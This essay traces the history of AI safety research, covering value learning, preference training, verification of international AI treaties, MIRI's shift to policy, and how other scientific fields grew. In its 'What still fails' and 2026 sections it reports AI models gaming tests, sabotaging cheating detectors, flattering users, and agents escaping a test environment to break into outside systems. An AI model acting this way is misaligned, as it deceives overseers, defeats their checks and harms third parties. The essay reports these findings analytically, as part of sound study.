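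The program Hibbard had criticised drew on some of his work. Muehlhauser and Helm cited him and Dewey for the idea that an AI's goals should concern the state of the world rather than a reward signal. The title page of Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) lists the institute as one of his two affiliations.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should do, "coherent extrapolated volition", went beyond learning what people value now. He explained "volition" with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A does what he asked without helping him. His volition is what he would choose if he knew the facts, which is box B.

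The AI would extrapolate Fred's volition by working out what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wishes he were. It would do this for everyone, allow for how people influence one another as they grow up together, and act where the results agree. It would also weigh how strong and settled those wishes were, so a strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60 percent. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need much more agreement to make something happen than to prevent something. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should ask a programmer or shut itself down.

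Nobody could implement this because its central step was missing. The AI would start with a model of Fred's mind and its own knowledge of the world, do what Yudkowsky called "something complicated", and produce Fred's volition. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless to write that step as an ordinary program. He expected to teach it to an AI that already had general intelligence, which nobody had in 2004.

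Checking the answer would have been just as hard. Fred can open box A and see that he was wrong, but he has no similar way to check what he would want after centuries of growing wiser. Yudkowsky expected the present Fred to find some of the results incomprehensible, so a correct extrapolation and a badly broken one could look the same to him.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the theory improved on the institute's earlier guidelines, which had relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken", but complained that it still discounted politics. Muehlhauser told Hibbard in 2012 that people were too confused about the question to state it precisely. They hadn't settled whether a mind copied onto a computer counts as human, or whether "values" means the brain's reward signals or the conclusions people would reach after reflection. Eckersley, in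 *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that ethicists have proved that no single formula can satisfy certain sets of reasonable-looking demands at once, so even perfect knowledge of everyone's wishes might not be enough.

### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Dewey found a question about value specification that could be stated mathematically. In "Learning What to Value" (2011), he argued that an agent built to maximise reward will pursue the reward itself, whatever its designers meant the reward to stand for. He proposed instead giving an agent several candidate utility functions and letting it learn which is right.

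*Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on value learning, explains the difference between seeking reward and learning values with an example of an AI whose owner sometimes calls its actions "friendly". A reward-seeking AI tries to get the owner to say the word as often as possible. A value learner treats the word as evidence of what the owner wants, and may do something helpful even if it expects no praise.

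In slightly simplified notation, Dewey's agent gives each possible action *a* this score and takes the action with the highest one:

score(*a*) = Σ_h P(*h* | *a*) × Σ_i P(*U_i* | *h*) × *U_i*(*h*)

Here *h* is one possible course of events, including everything the agent will see and do, and P(*h* | *a*) is its probability if the agent takes action *a*. *U_i*(*h*) is the value that the candidate utility function *U_i* assigns to those events, and P(*U_i* | *h*) is the probability that this candidate is the right one, given everything the agent has seen in *h*. The agent therefore judges each possible future by the average value its candidates assign to it, with each candidate weighted by its probability given the evidence in that future.

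*Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that brings you a sandwich at work or at home. Suppose the drone has two candidate utility functions. One gives 10 points for a sandwich at work and nothing for one at home, and the other does the reverse. The drone initially assigns the first a 60 percent probability. It can also message you to ask, which loses it 1 point for the delay, and your answers are right nine times out of ten.

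| Action | Score if you want it at work (60%) | Score if you want it at home (40%) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to work at once | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Fly home at once | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Ask, then follow the answer | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If you answer "home", the drone raises its probability that you want the sandwich at home from 40 percent to about 86 percent and flies there. The chance that you want home and say so is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36, and the chance that you want work but say "home" by mistake is 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06, so the new probability is 0.36 ÷ 0.42. If you answer "work", the probability of work rises from 60 percent to about 93 percent. Following your answer gets the sandwich to the right place nine times in ten, which is worth 9 points on average, or 8 after the delay.

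The drone asks because it is unsure and asking lowers its score only slightly. Nobody had to give it a rule about asking. If it had been 95 percent sure that you wanted the sandwich at work, flying there immediately would have scored 9.5, more than it could get by asking.

Dewey left it to the designers to supply the candidate utility functions and decide what counts as evidence for each. If the right utility function isn't among the candidates, the agent can't learn it from any amount of evidence. A bad rule for evidence is also dangerous because it can give the agent a reason to manipulate what it learns. Armstrong (2015) worked out when this happens in *Motivated Value Selection*.

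Suppose a sandwich delivered to your home is worth only 4 points, because it gets cold on the way, and the drone treats every answer as true. A neutral question scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 1, or 6.6. A leading question to which you always reply "work" scores 10 − 1, or 9, so the drone asks that one. A better-designed drone would account for the fact that the leading question gets the same reply whatever you want. It would learn nothing from the reply and score only 5. Armstrong described an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely.

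Dewey's problem was tractable, and several people worked on it. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares listed open questions about learning values from labelled examples, as in the smiling-face dispute. By 2018 there was enough related work for Everitt, Lea and Hutter to survey an "emerging field" in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. But most of these researchers already worried about superintelligence, and the agents they studied were theoretical.

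### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

Other researchers had been working on a similar question for their own reasons. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at Berkeley, published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes good behaviour and infers the reward that explains it. They wanted to understand how bees forage, and to build machines for tasks such as driving, in which people balance speed against safety but cannot write down how much weight they give each.

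Researchers who tried to infer rewards from behaviour immediately met a version of Yudkowsky's difficulty, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since every action then scores the same. Researchers have to add assumptions to choose among the rewards, and a wrong assumption can produce a wrong goal.

The two lines of work developed separately for years. Hibbard later listed his failure to cite inverse reinforcement learning as a weakness of his 2012 paper. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues described a robot that tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is, and so has a reason to watch the person and ask questions, much like Dewey's agent. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) made this uncertainty a general principle of AI design. Hibbard thought the book's ideas were very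 similar to his own and saw its publication as a form of vindication.

The method that reached ordinary users was simpler. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained a neural network, called a reward model, to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If it scores one clip at 2 and the other at 1, it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability e² ÷ (e² + e¹), about 73 percent. A second network then learned to get high scores. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had known how to specify in code.

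In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models by having contractors rank written answers. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same method.

This method is much closer to Hibbard's 2001 design than to Dewey's. Engineers first train a recogniser of human approval, then use it to reward a more capable system. They usually keep one reward model rather than a weighted set of candidates, so the system lacks the built-in reason to ask that Dewey's drone had. Yudkowsky's objection therefore applies to it, and Christiano's team had already seen a small example, in which a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

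### What still fails

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Hibbard had wanted machines to learn from people's visible pleasure. OpenAI gave more weight to a similar signal, and the model became more flattering. The fault was easy to notice and reverse, but a similar fault in a more capable system might not be.

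In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that recent models had cheated on its tasks. When asked to write a faster program, OpenAI's o3 instead found the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it as its own, and interfered with the timer. o3 cheated in about 30 percent of attempts on one set of AI research tasks, where it could read the scoring code, and in less than 1 percent of attempts on a larger set of other tasks.

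METR then asked o3 ten times whether one such trick was what the user had wanted, and it answered no every time. This helps settle the 2006 argument. Hibbard expected an intelligent machine to know what people mean, and o3 apparently did, but it cheated anyway because knowing what people want does not make a system pursue it. Muehlhauser made this distinction to Hibbard in 2012.

Anthropic researchers found in November 2025 that such cheating can lead to other misbehavior. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks. In 12 percent of trials after it learned to cheat, for example, the model sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but mostly did not misbehave in other ways. The effect of the same rewards therefore depended on how the model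 interpreted them, as one would expect if training examples are consistent with many possible lessons.

Nobody has a general solution for new situations either. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls this the "value generalization problem" and proposes using the connections among a person's values. For example, someone may value money mainly because it buys security, and a machine that represented this connection could predict when she would give money up.

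AI companies have not solved the problem as Yudkowsky posed it. *Value Learning*, a series of posts, calls the attempt to give an AI the one correct utility function "ambitious value learning" and treats it as very difficult. Preference training has the more modest goal of producing behaviour that people approve of when they see it. That has been enough to make language models useful, but it gives little assurance about what a model will do when people can't judge its work.

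### How much came from Friendly AI

The techniques in use came mostly from machine learning, and extrapolated volition contributed almost nothing to them. Ng and Russell published in the year the Singularity Institute opened and did not draw on its work. By the early 2010s, several groups were training systems on human ratings or comparisons, mainly because rewards are hard to write by hand. The formula that turns scores into predicted choices dates from 1952, when statisticians used it to rank things from paired comparisons.

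The Friendly AI program had more influence on who did the work and why. In 2012, Christiano helped with the institute's research on Löb's theorem, and Muehlhauser told Hibbard about a proposal by Christiano for specifying human values, which Muehlhauser thought was creative but full of difficulties. Christiano's 2017 paper listed concern about AI whose goals conflict with human values as one of its motives, and cited Bostrom's book on superintelligence.

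Preference training would probably have appeared without any of this, since companies needed a way to make language models follow instructions. It might have come a few years later, and its inventors might have paid less attention to how it fails. Although Yudkowsky's smiling-face example was a poor guide to what machines would be able to recognise, it was a good early description of reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. Researchers could study reward hacking properly only after machine learning had produced systems that did it.

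## Stopping AI development as a technical problem of verification

Bill Joy's proposal to give up dangerous research left researchers with nothing to study. The narrower idea of an international halt to AI development has since led to research problems, most of which come from the usual objection that nobody could check whether other countries were obeying a ban.

### Why nobody expected to be able to check

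The law professor John McGinnis (2010) set out the objection in detail in *Accelerating AI*. He argued that the United States would never give up AI alone, because its rivals would then have more reason to develop it. A global treaty would need inspectors, and international institutions were already unable to verify bans on nuclear weapons. McGinnis thought AI would be much harder to inspect. Like Joy, he pointed out that it needs far less infrastructure than a bomb. He added that there might be many routes to advanced AI, and that the research "can be done in a garage".

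He also explained why the scientists' oath Joy had suggested would fail. Many scientists would refuse it because they didn't share Joy's fears, and governments that wanted better weapons would not let their scientists keep it. Companies would pay people well to break it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep the oath would have trouble predicting which discoveries would eventually lead to dangerous AI.

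McGinnis rejected a ban on AI development because he considered the verification of a treaty "a nonstarter" given the technology and politics of the time. He wanted the government to fund research on friendly AI instead, with panels of scientists choosing the projects. But he admitted that officials couldn't define a friendly AI clearly enough to offer a prize for one, so nobody could check whether the research had succeeded.

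The Singularity Institute also considered a ban infeasible at the time. One of its researchers, Shulman (2011), discussed whether humanity would deliberately slow AI development, and pointed out that the military value of a lead might start an arms race instead.

### What an inspector could count

In 2010, it was reasonable to imagine AI research taking place in a garage. Developers then found that training models with more computation made them more capable, and the most advanced models came to need tens of thousands of specialised chips. Only a few companies can make these chips, and the chips' owners keep them in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. This makes a halt to AI development easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips but can't see researchers' ideas.

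*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines the things to be counted. An AI chip sits on a circuit board with its memory, several boards make up a server, and racks of connected servers make up a cluster. A data centre houses one or more clusters. The paper defines verification as checking whether a claim is true, so a treaty must first require governments to make claims. A government might declare where its data centres are, how many chips each contains and what programs the chips run. Inspectors would then look for evidence that the declaration was false.

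McGinnis's objection becomes a set of narrower questions:

- How many AI chips does a country have, and where are they?
- Are the chips training a new model or running an existing one?
- How much computation did a training run use?
- Can inspectors find this out without learning a company's or an army's secrets?

These problems meet the definition of tractable because an engineer could work on any of them, and test her results, without believing that AI might wipe out humanity. For example, she could build a device meant to detect training from a cluster's electricity use, ask a colleague to train a model secretly, and check whether the device detected it.

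### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses this amount to define a frontier model. A developer who wants to break the treaty in 90 days can estimate the number of chips from three assumptions:

- An H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. The newer B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15.
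- In practice the chips reach 40 percent of this speed, because they spend time waiting for data from one another.
- They run day and night for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds.

One H100 then performs 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 operations, or about 3.1 × 10^21. Dividing 10^26 by this number gives about 32,000 chips, though a developer with more time needs fewer.

| Length of the run | H100 chips | B200 chips |
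|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 32,000 | 14,000 |
| 180 days | 16,000 | 7,100 |
| 360 days | 8,000 | 3,600 |

If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, 32,000 of them use about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes. Inspectors can therefore look for large facilities with that much power.

It also determines how accurate inspectors have to be. A country with a million H100s could carry out the forbidden run with 3.2 percent of them, so a count with a 5 percent margin of error could miss it. And since a developer could instead use a quarter as many chips for a year, inspectors would need continuous records, not just an annual visit.

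The limit would probably have to fall over time. If researchers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after three years 4,000 H100s could produce in 90 days what had once taken 32,000. At a limit of 10^24 operations, about 320 H100s, which would fit in a single room, would be enough to break the treaty. A lower limit is therefore harder to verify, and McGinnis's garage scenario starts to look plausible again.

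### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The easiest task is tracking chips that a government has already declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that both sides watch the gates of a data centre so that no chips enter or leave unseen. It rates this as highly feasible in less than two years, partly because the START nuclear treaty already had rules for continuous monitoring. Existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides could monitor them. Inspectors might also install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips, to detect tampering.

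Cameras can show that a chip stayed in its rack, but not what it was calculating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from researchers at MIRI, tries to address this by limiting how quickly chips can exchange data. Thousands of chips training one model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions can work in small groups. Slow connections between the groups should therefore make large training runs impractical while chatbots keep working. Inspectors outside a building could also look for clues in its electricity use, heat and network traffic.

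If these checks don't give enough assurance, the draft requires the owner to switch the chips off, and inspectors then verify that they stay off. This would be very expensive for the owner, but checking that a chip is off is much easier than working out what it is doing.

Training has become harder to distinguish from ordinary use. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding good answers. While a model attempts a problem, its chips do much the same work as when it answers a customer. Researchers have also found ways to train a model across distant sites with slow connections. Either development could weaken a rule about data speeds.

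*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that verification also becomes difficult when a data centre mixes older, less efficient chips with newer ones, or AI chips with other kinds. An inspector who knows only the building's total electricity use can't tell a large number of old chips from a smaller number of new ones that could do more computation.

Undeclared data centres are the most serious gap in verification. To find one, governments would have to compare chip makers' sales records with the declared totals, or rely on spies and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to programmes for whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. Counting chips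 also does little to control trained models, because anyone who steals one can copy it like any other file.

Some experts still think the objection is decisive. Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that the difficulty of verification makes the development of advanced AI fundamentally harder to regulate than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to such AI. These doubts are reasonable, since no pair of rival governments has tried any of these methods on a working AI data centre. But they concern how well particular checks would work, which researchers can test, whereas McGinnis thought there was nothing to inspect.

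A treaty that covered only chips would also leave researchers free to find methods that need fewer of them, so governments might want to restrict research itself. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examined whether the US government could license models or classify AI research as secret. It concluded that the constitutional right to free speech might protect some of this work but would not rule out regulation.

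A modest slowdown might not need an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with American rules partly for this reason. The argument is much weaker for a long halt, because a country that keeps working will eventually overtake one that has stopped.

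### How MIRI came to work on treaties

MIRI, whose researchers had found the Löbian obstacle to proving that an AI's goals are stable, turned to treaties after losing faith in its own technical work. In 2017 it started a new, mostly unpublished line of research to find a way of building AI that people could direct safely, without relying on the usual methods for training neural networks.

In MIRI's December 2020 update, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the 2017 project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether the cause was the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the theory behind it. He also thought they were moving too slowly to finish before somebody built AI as capable as people. His assessment didn't cover the work on goal stability, which a small team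 continued.

The institute spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people until humanity understood the subject far better. The institute had previously put more hope in technical research because such an agreement seemed obviously difficult to enforce. It said it had changed its mind because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had responded to its warnings better than it expected.

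Most of its evidence came from 2023. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. At a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader began by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

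MIRI still thought policy was very unlikely to work, but it thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to. If governments would not agree to a halt, it wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. In May, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated more bluntly that the institute's objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide.

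Some people close to MIRI disagreed with the change. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, argued in a footnote to the January announcement that the institute was better at research than at public campaigns. She wanted it to do technical work that regulators could use, such as research on safety standards. A reader commented that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to making AI safe, so their slow progress was only weak evidence that the problem was too hard. This is a good point, but it is less reassuring to someone who expects dangerous AI within ten years, as most MIRI researchers polled in 2023 did.

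In December 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that technical research at the institute and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI had reserves of about $16 million, enough for just over two years, but didn't know whether the donors who had supported its earlier research would pay for the new strategy.

In practice, MIRI did some of what Thiergart wanted by hiring technical researchers to work on governance. Its earlier research had looked for a proof that an AI would keep its goals, but the governance work looked for evidence that governments would keep their commitments. One of the researchers, Aaron Scher, explained in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, that countries would want to verify compliance with a treaty rather than take each other's word. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website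 for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, also says that the treaty's stability depends on verification.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 names on the first day, and the letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,386.

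The signers worried that AI systems would soon take over AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these "technical and governance tools". They did not ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

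The signers included many of the best-known researchers at AI companies, among them Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted a count from the first evening of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and DeepMind. They made up about 10, 3 and 2 percent of staff respectively, based on estimates from LinkedIn.

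Soares thought the letter was "softpedaling". He objected that its opening merely called a good future "not guaranteed", when some experts thought AI would probably destroy civilisation. He also asked what use security measures and oversight would be against a machine that could improve itself. The letter probably had to be vague to get so many signatures, and Mowshowitz defended it on those grounds. The signers still asked for something close to the "off switch" that MIRI had proposed in 2024.

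In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to go further and immediately agree on a common framework for pacing. Later that month Amodei proposed that companies start by giving independent evaluators permanent access to their systems. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that competitors who agree to slow down may break American antitrust law, so the companies may need the government's help even if they all want to slow down. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), China suspected that the American calls for a slowdown were meant to stop it from catching up. A government with that suspicion would want to inspect American data centres, not just have its own inspected.

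### Research problems or alarming events

Calls to stop a technology may fail until they give researchers something to work on. The letter offers some support for this idea. Mowshowitz argued that people who thought it was too early to slow down could still sign it, because it asked only for preparation. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists faster work on verification among measures meant to be worthwhile even if AI never takes over AI research. A research problem evidently lets people cooperate without sharing the same fear. But a weaker request nearly always attracts more signatures, whether or not it involves research.

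The other possibility is that calls for a halt needed events to make them urgent. On 21 July 2026, a week before the letter, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. By then, the main verification papers had been available for about a year without producing a comparable response.

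The breach can't be the whole explanation, because those papers came before it. The letter's organisers probably also started before the breach, since a week is very little time to collect more than a thousand names from rival companies. The events of 2023 are a more likely explanation. MIRI cited them when it explained why it had turned to policy, and its researchers then wrote some of the verification proposals.

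Neither account gives enough weight to the change in AI itself. In 2010 no researcher could have made a ban checkable by restating it, because advanced AI didn't yet depend on enormous numbers of chips. Most of what inspectors could now count exists because companies built data centres for commercial reasons. This counts against the view that a warning becomes a field mainly because somebody finds a better way to state it.

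Governments can also adopt a ban without solving the problem of verification. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no system of inspections, and it has lasted even though the Soviet Union went on to run a large secret weapons programme. People who believe that one hidden AI project could kill everyone are unlikely to accept that level of cheating, so they need research on verification more than the diplomats of 1972 did.

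Alarming events probably explain why so many people wanted the option of slowing AI development in 2026, but the earlier research on verification better explains why it was reasonable for them to ask for tools. If engineers keep working on verification after public alarm fades, that will be stronger evidence of the research problem's importance than anything that happened in the summer of 2026.

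## Other explanations: money, community, methods and timing

Between 2012 and 2017, AI safety acquired large donors, well-stated technical problems and AI systems good enough to experiment on, so its history alone can't show which of these made it grow. Comparisons with fields outside AI that had only money or only a workable problem can help.

Luke Muehlhauser made such a comparison after he left MIRI in May 2015 for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) asked how young fields grow and whether donors can speed up their growth. He chose cases partly because they resembled AI risk research in mid-2016 and partly because good histories of them existed. Bioethics was the only field he studied fairly thoroughly, and he warned that his impressions of the others were even more likely to be mistaken.

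### A technical field that stalled and an ethical one that grew

Molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines, was the source of Joy's "gray goo". Eric Drexler's popular book *Engines of Creation* made it famous in 1986. In 1992 he published *Nanosystems*, a long technical book with many calculations that a chemist or physicist could check. Yet the field never attracted much money or scientific attention. When President George W. Bush signed the US government's nanotechnology programme into law in 2003, its organisers largely excluded Drexler and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

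Muehlhauser granted that the whole explanation might be that the machines are not feasible. But he also suspected that the advocates had made enemies. They wrote for a popular audience before doing much technical work, and they were dismissive of chemistry, the field from which they most needed recruits. Chemists resented the attention the advocates received, and some wrongly believed that large grants had come with it.

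Muehlhauser saw the same pattern in cryonics, the freezing of people whom current medicine can't save, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Cryobiologists, who study living things at low temperatures, changed the rules of their professional societies to keep cryonicists out. They also threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser took this account from a history by a cryonicist, who he noted might be biased. He was very uncertain whether such hostility had slowed either field.

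Nanotechnology is evidence against the claim that a tractable problem is enough to start a field, but only if its problem was tractable. A chemist could find an error in Drexler's calculations, but because she couldn't build the machine, she couldn't tell whether a correct calculation had brought it any closer. MIRI's work on goal stability has the same weakness.

Bioethics, the field whose name Veruggio borrowed for roboethics, grew quickly without a central technical problem. Until the 1960s, doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. New questions then arose from heart transplants and from scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Most doctors didn't want to spend time on these questions, so theologians and philosophers took them up.

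Donors helped bioethicists. The Rockefeller Foundation was an early supporter of the Hastings Center, the first major institute for bioethics. In 1971, the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute at Georgetown University. Within three years, it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. When government commissions and courts needed experts on medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists were available. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84 percent did.

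Muehlhauser estimated that all this took $10 million to $20 million in funding from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He thought bioethics would have grown much more slowly without that money, but said it was hard to be sure.

But money can't be the whole explanation. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker, who compared the United States with Europe. The same disruptive treatments arrived in both places, but doctors' organisations in Britain and the Netherlands kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. The American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience since 1903, so American officials had to look elsewhere for advice.

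Bioethics shows that a field can grow around urgent questions that nobody has made technical. A philosopher in 1970 could easily start work on who should get a scarce dialysis machine. She had no agreed way to tell whether her answer was right, but hospitals and judges needed some answer soon. Roboethics later benefited from a similar demand, since companies and legislators needed rules for products already on sale. Bioethics did not grow out of a warning about AI, so it can't strictly refute a claim about such warnings.

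### A field with easy problems and generous donors

Law and economics, which uses economics to analyse legal rules, better supports the explanation based on tractable problems. In Muehlhauser's account, which follows a history by the political scientist Steven Teles, economists had a ready method that lawyers had barely applied to whole areas of law. Douglas Baird, later dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that great work was easy to do. He joked that he got tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

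The field also had rich supporters. A conservative fund helped bring one of its founders to Chicago. The law professor Henry Manne raised money for economics courses for judges, and by 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended one. Between 1985 and 1989, the Olin Foundation and others gave at least $4.45 million, much of it for programmes at leading law schools.

Other conservative legal groups also had donors but did much worse at first. They organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who tended to abandon their free-market principles when a government policy would help their own companies. The groups mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits and had no detailed agenda. This comparison suggests that money achieves more when recipients have easy research to do. But these groups recovered after a critical report in 1980 persuaded donors to change their strategy, and the best-known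 success, the Federalist Society, needed no research problem because it mainly organised debates and introduced conservative lawyers to one another.

### Ten technologies and 29 possible causes

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried to make such comparisons less dependent on anecdotes. They studied ten fields that aim to develop a technology, including fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines. For each year of a field's history, they recorded which of 29 possible causes were present, such as a famous supporter, a working prototype or interest from governments. They also judged when, if ever, each field became "self-sustaining", meaning it could attract money and experts without relying on one small group.

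They judged that eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining, after a median of 18 years. The other two were Drexler's kind of nanotechnology and a programme to repair the damage that causes ageing.

All ten fields received at least about $2 million a year from funders willing to accept failure. The two unsuccessful fields had received such funding for a decade or more, so Snodin concluded that it is not enough. Unlike the other eight, these two had no early prototypes and were opposed by mainstream scientists. Fame seems to have mattered less, since many of the successful fields took off without a prestigious advocate or much public awareness.

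Fields with more favourable conditions were also more likely to succeed. A field with fewer than 13 of the 29 conditions was unlikely to become self-sustaining in the following year, while one with more than 20 had a good chance. A single cause, whether money or a well-stated problem, does not easily explain this pattern.

A prototype is the condition closest to a tractable problem, because people can test it, improve it and see whether the improvement worked. But Snodin pointed out that a missing prototype might only mean that the goal is very ambitious and far away. The data are also rough, because he and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field, mostly using Wikipedia and web searches. The same person decided when each condition was present and when the field took off, and could have unintentionally matched the two.

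Their short histories of the fields show how much the causes varied. Snodin and Kinniment, in *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining*, call these histories speculative, but four are worth comparing:

- Quantum computing was a niche subject until 1994, when the mathematician Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break widely used codes. The US government announced funding within about two years.
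- DNA nanotechnology depended on one researcher, Ned Seeman, for about 20 years. Many groups joined once better tools for making and examining DNA structures became available.
- Work on RNA vaccines stalled in the mid-1990s because the injected RNA had deadly side effects in animals. Two scientists worked on the problem for about a decade, and commercial interest began after a solution appeared in 2005.
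- Fusion research expanded after a false report of success in 1951 convinced several governments that a race had begun.

Quantum computing is the strongest evidence that a technical idea matters, because Shor's result came before most of the money. RNA vaccines suggest that a well-defined problem isn't enough to start a field. Researchers knew exactly what was wrong and could test a remedy on animals, but funders thought the research had reached a dead end. Two people worked on the problem for ten years, and a field grew only after they had solved it.

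### Krauss's case for new methods

Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, proposed a much simpler explanation in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025). He traced the origins of more than 350 major fields, examining the methods and tools that made each one possible and the circumstances of the scientists who founded it. He concluded that new fields consistently emerge when somebody develops a new method or tool. For example, particle detectors launched high-energy physics, and randomised controlled trials started experimental economics.

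In about a quarter of the cases, the field is itself the method, as with X-ray crystallography and econometrics. New statistical techniques, X-ray devices, microscopes and spectrometers each made more than ten fields possible. Krauss rejected the idea that the fields share particular theories, large teams, more funding or luck.

Krauss (2026) explains more clearly what he counts as a method in *Discovery tools*, his work on Nobel prizes. He defines methods as systematic techniques and tools as systematic instruments. Both must help people observe, measure or analyse the world and be useful for more than one question. In that work, he counts a discovery as relying on a new method if the method was recent and the discoverer was the first to apply it to that problem.

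The same work contains his best evidence against money as an explanation. He examined the ten methods and tools that led to the most prize-winning discoveries, including the electron microscope and a technique for copying DNA. He estimates that the first version of each cost less than $10,000 in 2025 prices. Ernest Lawrence built his first particle accelerator for about $25, or $467 in 2025 prices. But these figures cover only materials, and most of the inventors worked at universities or companies that already paid for their laboratories.

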